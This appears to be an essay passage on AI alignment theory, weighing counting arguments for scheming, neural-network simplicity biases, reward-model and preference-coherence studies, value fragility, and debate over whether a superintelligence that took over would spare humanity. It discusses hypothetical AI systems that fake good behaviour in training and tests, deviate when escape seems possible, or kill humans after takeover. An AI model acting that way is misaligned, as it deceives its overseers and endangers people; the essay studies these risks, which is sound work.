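Belrose and Pope criticize an argument about scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training because it plans to pursue other goals later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, describes this argument and calls it the strict counting argument. Its premise is that a very wide range of goals would give a system a reason to scheme, while a system that earns high reward without scheming needs fairly specific goals. Its conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer, because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers that earn high reward. Carlsmith relies more on a "hazy" version, in which the many ways of becoming a schemer are only a reason to take the possibility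 seriously.

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody.

1. A network that has learned the real pattern in its training data must give particular answers to new questions.
2. A network that has merely memorised its training data (one that overfits) can give almost any answers to new questions.
3. So there are more possible networks that overfit than networks that generalise.
4. So training will probably produce a network that overfits.

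They apply it to a network that other researchers trained to add pairs of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so there are about 10 to the power of 430 million functions from pairs to sums. The researchers trained the network on 992 problems, and about 10 to the power of 430 million functions still answer all of these correctly. Almost none of those functions gets even half of the other problems right, but the network learned to add.

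Networks can overfit, so an inability to overfit isn't the explanation either. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for failing on new examples. These networks scored almost perfectly on their training data but no better than chance on a separate test, while a network trained in the ordinary way got 98.5 per cent of the test right. The weights of the networks that failed to generalize were usually close to those of networks that generalized well.

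The parody is effective against anyone who gives every function equal weight. Equal weighting again assumes independence, so the 992 correct answers are no evidence about the network's answer to the next problem, just as ten liked outcomes are no evidence about the eleventh. The success of trained networks is strong evidence against this assumption, at least for the functions that networks compute from inputs to outputs.

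Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, agrees that nobody should count functions. He would count programs or weights instead, and he denies that this leads to overfitting. Suppose some data points lie on a straight line, and we fill a 1,000-bit memory at random. If a program for the line takes 100 bits, there are 2⁹⁰⁰ ways to fill the rest of the memory. If a program that memorises the points and does something arbitrary elsewhere takes 900 bits, there are only 2¹⁰⁰ ways. There are more arbitrary functions than lines, but far fewer programs compute each one.

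This repairs the method, but somebody would still have to establish whether more settings of a network's weights lead to schemers than to other systems. Hubinger concedes that we don't understand the space of weights well enough to count in it effectively.

Ryan Greenblatt thinks the comparison with overfitting attacks a straw man, since people who made such arguments usually talked about bits and complexity. He finds a different version at least somewhat reasonable, though he doesn't claim it is solid. A capable network predicts many things about the distant future but needs only one representation of what its trainers reward. If one of its internal predictions became its goal more or less at random, that goal would probably concern the distant future. This version counts the predictions inside a network, which are another possible space to count over, and assumes that training picks among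 them fairly evenly.

Carlsmith replies that the failure of one counting argument may be little evidence against another. Suppose Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. With no other information, we would think he very likely chose a Chinese one. We then learn that Bob also had a choice between a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and that he played golf. Counting the options would have misled us about his leisure activity, but this should hardly change our estimate of where he ate. Similarly, the fact that networks don't overfit should reassure us about scheming only if whatever prevents overfitting also prevents scheming.

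Simplicity is the obvious candidate for what prevents overfitting, but it may not prevent scheming. In the comments under Belrose and Pope's essay, Steven Byrnes argues that counting and simplicity are two ways of looking at the same thing. He imagines a program that sets its goal to whatever bits happen to be in the computer's memory. This program is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness, and most of the goals it could end up with are not helpfulness. Carlsmith complains that discussions of this subject are often vague about what simplicity is and how training selects for it.

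Byrnes's program has a separate slot for a goal. Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce such a slot, because training a whole network for a task generally works better than building it from reusable parts, and because a system that could pursue any goal would have to keep information that its present goal doesn't need. They also discuss Michael Huemer's proposal that we apply the principle of indifference only to whatever explains everything else. Under this proposal, we could be indifferent between goals if a goal in a slot explains a system's behaviour, but not if a goal is just our summary of a pattern in that behaviour, as Belrose and Pope believe.

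Their essay also appeals directly to similarity. They say networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. But as with the lottery ticket, a sharp change in behaviour doesn't require a sharp change in values. A schemer might assign very similar values to similar outcomes and still change its behaviour, because the sign is evidence that the consequences of its actions have changed.

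Another reader of the essay describes an experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023), who trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of going for the coin. When the coin was somewhere else in a couple of per cent of the training games, the agent learned to collect it, even though astronomically many strange rules would have fitted those games equally well. Byrnes replies that such agents are far too limited to scheme, so their good behaviour is weak evidence about how agents that could scheme would behave.

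Belrose and Pope put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 per cent. The parody alone can't justify a figure that low, because refuting an argument for scheming is not evidence that scheming won't happen. Support for the figure would have to come from their claims about the biases of training.

### The distribution that training produces

Belrose asks elsewhere how anyone has defined a measure over possible minds that isn't "totally arbitrary". She suggests that systems trained on similar data may arrive at similar values, much as separate species evolve similar features. One could naturally extend this view to say that the only non-arbitrary distribution is the one that training produces.

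We can define the distribution over value functions by training a network many times with different random starting weights and recording how often each value function results. The network's design, training data and training method stay the same each time. This gives "a random value function" a definite meaning, just as specifying how the chords are drawn gives "a random chord" a definite meaning in Bertrand's paradox.

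I think this is the right distribution to aim for, but it is hard to use because we have to estimate which of many possible designs and datasets developers will choose. We also can't run the experiment on machines that nobody knows how to build yet, so predictions about them have to rely on theory or on evidence from smaller systems.

People who agree to use this distribution can still disagree about what it looks like. *Superintelligence's goals are likely to be random*, an online essay, argues that training gives us almost no control over the goals of a very capable agent. If the agent knows that training will change it whenever it gets a low reward, it will try for a high reward whatever it ultimately wants. An agent that wants paperclips and one that wants staples will then behave identically, so training does not favour either.

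This argument only works if an agent already has goals and understands its situation while training is still shaping it. The essay says that an agent may have goals before that point, but that further training will probably replace it with a different agent whose goals are stored elsewhere. Even if that is right, goals can be random without the values of different outcomes being independent. If reward doesn't affect the goals, they depend on how the network's weights happen to encode them, and our single-neuron example shows that random weights can give similar outcomes similar values. The essay itself says in a footnote that there may be a bias towards goals with short descriptions.

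### Are trained networks biased towards simple functions?

Researchers have studied how well random weights predict the results of training. According to the volume hypothesis, most of the weight settings that fit a network's training data also do well on new data, so training succeeds mainly because good settings are common. The alternative is that the training method itself favours good settings. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction most reduces the errors.

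Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, investigated why earlier experiments disagreed. One team drew weights at random until a network fitted up to 32 training examples, and found that networks chosen this way did worse on new data than networks trained by gradient descent. Another team used larger datasets and a different method, and found that most of the weight settings that fitted the training data well did about as well on new data as gradient descent or better.

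Pakman and colleagues trained small networks to recognise images of digits and clothing, using 30, 300 or 600 training images. Each network had about 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. There were too many settings of the weights to check them all, so they used a random walk that tends to avoid results it has already visited often to estimate how many of the settings that fit every training image reach each level of accuracy on new images.

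The advantage of gradient descent over random settings generally shrank as the training set grew. So for these networks, counting weight settings predicts the result of training better when there is more data. With little data, we also need to know how the training method chooses among the settings. Six hundred images is still a very small training set, and none of these networks has anything like a final goal.

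Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimated the size of the region around a trained network within which its weights can vary without changing its behaviour much. Overfitted networks had smaller regions, so drawing weights at random would be less likely to produce one. This suggests why the parody's conclusion is false: there are many more ways to overfit, but each takes up less of the weight space.

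The bias towards simple functions depends on how we set up a network. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reviews evidence that random networks of a common type are exponentially biased towards simple functions of yes-or-no inputs. But the bias disappears in a "chaotic" regime, which developers don't normally use. In the extreme case, every function becomes equally likely, so a network's outputs for different inputs are independent.

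*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) defines P(f) as the probability that random weights produce the function f. The earlier work it builds on found that this probability obeys a bound of roughly the form

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) − b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity and a and b don't depend on f. The bound prevents complex functions from being likely. It doesn't guarantee that any particular simple function is likely.

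That earlier work, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), sampled up to 100 million random parameter settings of a network with seven yes-or-no inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ functions of seven such inputs. If they were all equally likely, the chance of getting any function twice in 100 million draws would be less than one in 10²². But some functions came up often enough to estimate their probabilities from their frequencies. Estimates made this way may be far too high for functions that appeared only once.

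In these studies, a function counts as simple if its list of outputs compresses well. Parity compresses well if the compression program can detect the pattern, but flipping any one input bit reverses its output. So a general bias towards simplicity doesn't by itself show that networks give similar inputs similar outputs.

### Do reward models score equivalent answers alike?

A reward model is a network that scores possible answers to a question. Developers train it on human judgments, then use its scores to train language models. It is the closest thing in common use to an explicit value function, so we can test directly whether it gives interchangeable outcomes equal values.

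*reWordBench* (2025) does this with 28 ways of altering a reward model's inputs. In one of them, a language model is told to paraphrase the text while keeping its meaning completely the same. Two texts count as interchangeable here if they mean the same thing, so a reward model that scored answers only on their meaning would give the original and the paraphrase the same score.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses the benchmark to compare methods of training reward models, notes that some of the alterations imitate everyday noise and may not perfectly preserve meaning. One of them converts text to speech and back, which could easily change a name or a number. If the score then falls, the reward model may be responding to a real difference in meaning.

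A reward model isn't necessarily mistaken when it gives different scores to two answers with the same meaning. One answer may be clearer, and the people whose judgments trained the model may have preferred clear answers. We have to decide whether wording could justify a preference before we can call the two answers interchangeable by the justification standard. Both of these works look for ways to make reward models more robust to rewording, so developers evidently can't assume that reworded answers will receive equal scores.

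A language model's values may also differ from the scores of the reward model used to train it, as the game with the coin illustrates.

### Are language models' stated preferences coherent?

Researchers have also asked language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether the answers stay consistent when an outcome changes slightly. They took statements from an earlier study and used a language model to write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, forming a seven-step "ladder" from least to most desirable. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision. A second language model then checked each ladder's order, which left 100.

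They compared every step of every ladder with 30 fixed statements, asking about each pair 20 times. A model that prefers a good outcome to some alternative should be at least as likely to prefer an improved version of that outcome. A model passed on a given ladder and statement only if its rate of choosing the ladder's outcome never fell from one step to the next.

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
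|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Every model did better with time to reason, but the largest model did worse than the mid-sized one with or without that time. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers overstated how coherent such models are.

The test is strict, as they acknowledge, because a single small fall anywhere in the seven steps counts as a failure. If the six moves from one step to the next failed independently, a pass rate of 58.6 per cent would mean that each move succeeded about 91 per cent of the time. The test would also misclassify a model that consistently preferred less of what the ladder increases, failing it even though we could predict its choices perfectly.

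This tests the order of the values, and close outcomes can be in the right order even if their values are far apart. Our threshold agent, which gives no value to a paperclip shorter than 30 mm, would pass on a ladder of increasing lengths, because the value it assigns never falls as the clip gets longer. An agent that wanted the length to be an even number of thousandths of a millimetre would fail on many ladders. So the results tell us more directly whether a model's preferences follow recognisable features than how fast its values change with the distance between outcomes.

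The earlier study, *Utility Engineering* (2025), gave 23 language models forced choices between pairs of outcomes. Its main evidence of coherence was transitivity. If a model made every choice by tossing a coin, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle like Maurice's. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1 per cent. The study then fitted a value function to each model's choices, allowing for some randomness. This function predicted larger models' choices more accurately.

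Ajayi and colleagues object that such representations are easy to obtain. The objection is correct for our purposes, since an agent with 500 independently drawn values would also make perfectly transitive choices. To find out whether similar outcomes get similar values, we have to vary the outcomes in a controlled way, as they did.

### What an agent's choices can hide

An agent's choices depend on its beliefs as well as its values. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which infers preferences from behaviour in games, points out that an agent can value an action differently when its expectations change, even if its preferences stay the same.

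Suppose an agent can keep something worth 3 or share it. Sharing gets it something worth 6 if its partner returns the favour and nothing otherwise. If the agent thinks the partner will return the favour with probability 0.6, sharing has an expected value of 3.6, so it shares. If it thinks the probability is 0.4, the expected value is 2.4, so it doesn't. Someone who saw only the two choices might conclude that the agent's values had changed, or that it valued two nearly identical situations very differently.

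Stated preferences also don't separate final goals from instrumental ones. If a model says it prefers more computing power but wants it only as a means, its answer is little evidence of what it would do once it had enough.

The harder problem is an agent that chooses its answers to make a good impression. Suppose we think a system is equally likely to want to help people or to be a pretender, which wants something else but acts helpful during tests. If a pretender always passes, the probability that the system is a pretender stays at 50 per cent however many tests it passes. If a pretender has a 1 per cent chance of failing each test, independently of the others, a system that passes 100 tests has about a 27 per cent chance of being a pretender. The value of the tests depends on how good a pretender would be at passing them, which we can't learn from the test results alone.

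The same applies to tests of similarity. A capable pretender could give equal scores to paraphrases and rank every ladder in the expected order, because it knows we expect an ordinary agent to do so. Its own value function could still assign an unrelated number to every outcome, if it had enough memory to store such a function.

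## Why small differences in value can still decide what an agent does

Our graded agent's value for a paperclip rises evenly between 20 mm and 40 mm. Suppose another agent's value falls evenly over the same range. Both agents value similar clips similarly, since one millimetre never matters much to either. But they disagree about every choice between clips of different lengths, and each agent's favourite clip is the other's least favourite. So an agent that values similar outcomes similarly may still have values nothing like ours.

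An agent's sensitivity to small differences in outcomes also doesn't imply that its values differ from another agent's. Two agents with the same 30 mm threshold have identical value functions, even though a difference of a thousandth of a millimetre across that threshold can matter enormously to both.

People who worry that a machine's values might be slightly wrong are comparing its value function with the correct one. They need a way to measure distance between value functions as well as between outcomes, and different measures lead to very different conclusions.

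### Two value functions that agree on every outcome

Suppose V is our value function, U is a machine's, and the two differ by at most ε on every outcome. The machine chooses act A, which has the highest expected utility according to U, but we would have chosen B. We assume that we and the machine agree about the probabilities. Expected utility is an average of values, so the expected utilities that U and V give to any act also differ by at most ε. Therefore:

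1. EU_V(A) ≥ EU_U(A) − ε.
2. EU_U(A) ≥ EU_U(B), because the machine chose A.
3. EU_U(B) ≥ EU_V(B) − ε.

Putting these together,

EU_V(A) ≥ EU_V(B) − 2ε.

If the value a machine assigns to each outcome is within ε of ours, the outcome it chooses is worth at most 2ε less to us than the best one available. The loss can be that large. Suppose we value two outcomes at 1 and 0.98, and the machine assigns 0.99 to both. Then ε is 0.01, and the machine may pick the second outcome, which we value 0.02 less than the first.

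*On the fragility of values*, an online essay, reaches a similar conclusion about a machine that maximises our value function plus a small extra term. If the extra term can't change the total by much, a world run by this machine will still be good. The essay argues that values are reasonably robust once somebody has fully spelled them out, and that the fragile part is defining them.

A loss of 0.02 is small only relative to the whole scale. Suppose we give 0 to an empty universe and 1 to a flourishing civilisation in every galaxy we could reach, with value proportional to size. Everyone on Earth then accounts for far less than 0.02, so a machine could keep the loss below 0.02 and still let them all die.

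### One wrong outcome in a million

The proof requires U and V to be close on every outcome. Suppose there are a million outcomes, and our values for them are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The machine assigns the same values as we do, except that it values our least favourite outcome at 1.01. If it can bring about any outcome, it chooses that one, even though its values differ from ours by only about one millionth on average and the correlation between the two sets of values is above 0.99999.

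The same machine is almost harmless if it has little power. If it can choose only among ten randomly selected outcomes, the chance that they include the bad one is 1 in 100,000. With a thousand outcomes, the chance is 1 in 1,000. When the bad outcome is not among the options, the machine chooses what we would have chosen. Its good record with few options is therefore weak evidence of what it would do with many.

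A strict enough Lipschitz bound on both value functions rules out an isolated disagreement, because if U and V agree at one outcome, they can't differ much at a very similar one. But this helps only if we have compared them at outcomes similar to the one in question, and a powerful machine may be able to create outcomes unlike any that people have considered.

A small error can also do great harm because an agent can collect the same reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent whose reward is correct in every state except one. That state is useful only as a means to the real goal, but it earns the agent a twentieth of the reward for reaching the goal. If reaching the goal earns 100 and the agent must then spend 999 steps in an ordinary state that earns nothing, pursuing the goal earns about 0.1 per step. Staying in the intermediate state earns 5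 per step, so the agent stays there and never reaches the goal. Its reward function differs from the correct one by only 5 in one state, but over a thousand steps the difference adds up to 5,000.

### Leaving one thing out

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless goals inherited in detail from human morality shape it. He imagines a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, which finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. A second mind wants the feeling of making discoveries and helping friends, but doesn't care whether it does either. A third makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure such a mind is possible.

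He claims that at least two omissions would each be disastrous, not that every omission would be. His examples are also consistent with the 2ε bound. The mind without boredom differs from us by one item on a list of values, but the difference is huge for some outcomes, since it gives its highest value to endless repetition, which we consider nearly worthless.

One reader of *On the fragility of values* objects that a machine may produce a lot of something without trying to maximise it. The modern world makes a great deal of carbon dioxide, for example, though hardly anyone wants it. We therefore need to know whether the things a machine doesn't care about would get in the way of the things it does care about.

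*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a model in which small differences in value always decide what a machine does. People care about several attributes of the world, but the machine maximises a proxy that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so once the machine has used them all, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. If the machine settles on a final state, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the machine could lower an omitted attribute a little more and use the freed resources to raise one that the proxy includes.

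"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a system that recommends content online. Its designers value the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of these four amounts can't add up to more than 100. But the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure.

We can choose a starting point and suppose that no attribute can fall below 0. The last column shows the result of multiplying the attributes instead of adding them.

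| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Sum of all four | Product of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 6.4 | 18.8 | 369 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 20 | 625 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 0 |

At first the system makes things better, even though its goal is incomplete. It then goes past the best point and leaves everyone worse off than at the start. The final state still has about 70 per cent of the highest possible value if value is the sum of the attributes, but none if it is their product. Yudkowsky's examples resemble the last column, because he thinks endless repetition makes a future worthless however pleasant the repeated experience is.

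Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result. Under two conditions, a machine that keeps maximising a fixed proxy will eventually push people's utility below any given level. The first condition is roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

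The human's value function and the proxy are both continuous in this model. The machine does harm because it ignores something people care about, and it would still do harm even if it always gave similar states similar values.

The harm disappears if the machine can keep the omitted attributes at their present levels, because the proxy and people's utility then rise together. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this is hard when the attributes are many and unknown. People could also change the proxy as circumstances change. In the example, they could replace it when all four attributes reach 5. This helps only if the machine lets people change its goal, doesn't waste resources, and works slowly enough for them to react.

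### A narrow target that people may still hit

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how much of the future's possible value we would get if humanity survived but made no serious effort to bring about the best outcomes. They give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, where "best feasible" means so good that only about one in 10,000 futures would match it. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5, making it better than a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

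In the simplest model, a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. With five factors, the average value is about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile has a value of 0.48, and by our calculation only about 1.5 per cent of futures have at least half that value. A future that scores 1 on four factors and 0.05 on the fifth has a value of 0.05, although its average score is 0.81.

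The result also depends on how value grows with resources. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect civilisation that fills only the Milky Way has about one 20-billionth the value of the best feasible future, because we could affect about 20 billion galaxies. If value has an upper limit, a much smaller civilisation could come close to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most theories with such a limit are demanding for another reason. On one of them, a civilisation spread across about 10²² stars could fail to be mostly great because it used a single star's worth of resources for something bad.

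This claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's. One contributor to *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value needn't be barren. Someone living in it could have an excellent life. Our own world, even without its suffering, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible.

*Convergence and Compromise*, a companion essay from Forethought, argues that a good future isn't necessarily unlikely just because few possible futures are good. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because engineers try to build them. Similarly, people who know what a good future would be like and want one could bring it about.

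One essay compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who set out from the same place in different directions are still close together after ten metres, but could be very far apart after a hundred miles. Today, someone who cares only about pleasant experiences and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences can agree on curing diseases. With much better technology, the first might fill the future with minds in constant bliss that want almost nothing, which the second would consider a waste.

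MacAskill once estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is less than 1 per cent of what it could be. He raised this estimate to between 5 and 10 per cent because of the arguments in the companion essay.

### A little sunlight for Earth

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Suppose a machine can build a Dyson shell, a structure that surrounds the Sun and collects all its light, and the machine values a future only by the share of sunlight it collects. It then assigns a value of 1 to a complete shell and 0.99999999955 to a shell with a hole that lets sunlight reach Earth.

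If we measure distance by energy, these futures are extremely close, and the machine values them almost equally. But a strict maximiser takes the better of two options however small the difference, so it completes the shell and Earth freezes. Diminishing returns don't change this. If the machine values the square root of its share, the hole reduces that value by about half as much, but a complete shell is still better.

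In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky uses this case against people who think machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He compares it to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he won't give it unless he wants to.

Yudkowsky adds that if a machine did want humans to survive, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. Eight billion people at 100 watts each use about 800 gigawatts, or roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

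Some readers reasonably object to the comparison with Arnault, but their objections rely on him having some sympathy for other people, and Yudkowsky's argument is about a machine that has none. In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader points out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. Another suggests imagining that he took over your company, which made $77 a year, and that you asked him to keep paying you that amount so that you didn't starve.

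### Trade and satisficing

Humans might try to trade for their sunlight, since under the economic law of comparative advantage two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that the law takes the existence of both countries for granted. It doesn't guarantee that humans could use Earth's sunlight to make something worth more to the machine than what it could make with the same light. Horses could still do useful work after people invented cars, but that work was often worth less than their hay.

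Gains from trade therefore don't guarantee our survival, though a machine might still trade with us. As another reader in the same discussion argues, we also need to know how much the machine would lose by taking the light by force.

A machine might instead satisfice, which means accepting any option that is good enough. If its standard is 0.999, a shell with a hole and a complete shell both pass, so the machine has no reason either to leave Earth's light or to take it. Yudkowsky thinks satisficing is also unstable, because building a second machine that maximises could be good enough too. He expects companies to replace machines that don't try hard with ones that do, because those will solve more problems and make more money.

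### How much the machine would have to care

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares argues that a machine indifferent to humans would destroy them, because it could use the energy in living things in addition to the Sun's and would have reason to stop humans from building a rival superintelligence.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replies that the machine would gain very little by killing humans. He guesses that its resources would increase by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. If it will collect sunlight for five billion years, a month's delay would lose it about one part in 50 billion of that sunlight. Because these amounts are so small, he thinks even a very slight preference for or against human survival would matter more.

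We can add such a preference to the machine's value function:

V = E + kS,

where E is the share of sunlight it collects, S is 1 if it spares Earth and 0 if it doesn't, and k is how much it cares. If the lost light is the only cost, the machine spares Earth when k is greater than 4.5 parts in ten billion.

| k, in parts per ten billion | Net gain from sparing Earth, in parts per ten billion | What the machine does |
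|---|---|---|
| −1 (slight dislike) | −5.5 | Takes the light |
| 0 | −4.5 | Takes the light |
| 1 | −3.5 | Takes the light |
| 10 | +5.5 | Spares Earth |

The machines in the last two rows both care about humans, and their values differ by less than one part in a billion on every outcome. By the 2ε bound, each would lose almost nothing if the other chose, but humans survive under only one of them.

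Whether a machine is likely to care enough depends on how we expect k to vary. If k comes from a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of one thousandth, it exceeds the threshold almost exactly half the time. If the standard deviation is one part in ten billion, it does so about three times in a million. Christiano expects preferences to form messily, and thinks there are many ways a machine could come to care slightly about the civilisation that created it. He observes that people spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on things like preserving the environment and respecting gods they don't believe in.

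Soares thinks that making a machine care even slightly about humans, in a way that survives as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right values. He considers it moderately likely that a machine would care a little about something resembling humans. But such a machine might prefer to replace us with improved copies, which he would still count as killing us.

The machine may have more than two options. Suppose it values sparing Earth at 10 parts in ten billion, and values building creatures it likes better from Earth's material at 20 parts in ten billion. It would then build the creatures, even though it would have spared us if the only alternative had been a little more sunlight. Another reader worries that a machine with small human-like preferences might also enjoy having power over others, in which case surviving could be worse than dying.

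Other losses could be much larger than the lost sunlight. Suppose the machine has a rival, and the delay needed to protect Earth raises its chance of losing everything by 1 percentage point. This lowers its expected value by about 0.01, more than 20 million times the value of Earth's sunlight. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. He puts the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths at about 50 per cent.

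Small rewards could also be enough to make a machine spare us. Christiano suggests that humans who kept control of their machines might run simulations in which a machine wrongly believes it has taken over, and then reward it for behaving kindly. If a machine thinks it has a one-in-a-million chance of being in such a simulation, a reward worth 0.045 per cent of the Sun's output would make up for the sunlight it would lose by sparing us. Soares is sceptical of several arguments of this kind, though he finds it plausible that a machine might preserve records of human brains to sell to aliens.

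### What a small difference limits

If a machine's values for two futures differ by at most δ, it loses at most δ in value by choosing the worse one. In the sunlight case, δ is 4.5 parts in ten billion, so any payment, penalty or preference worth more than that would make the machine spare Earth. But the machine could value the two futures similarly without having any such incentive.

A machine that valued only sunlight would also leave the hole if collecting Earth's light had more than a 4.5-in-ten-billion chance of ruining the whole project. But if Soares is right that surviving humans could build a rival, leaving them alone is risky too. The machine would then have to compare the two risks, and a difference of one in a billion would outweigh the value of the light.
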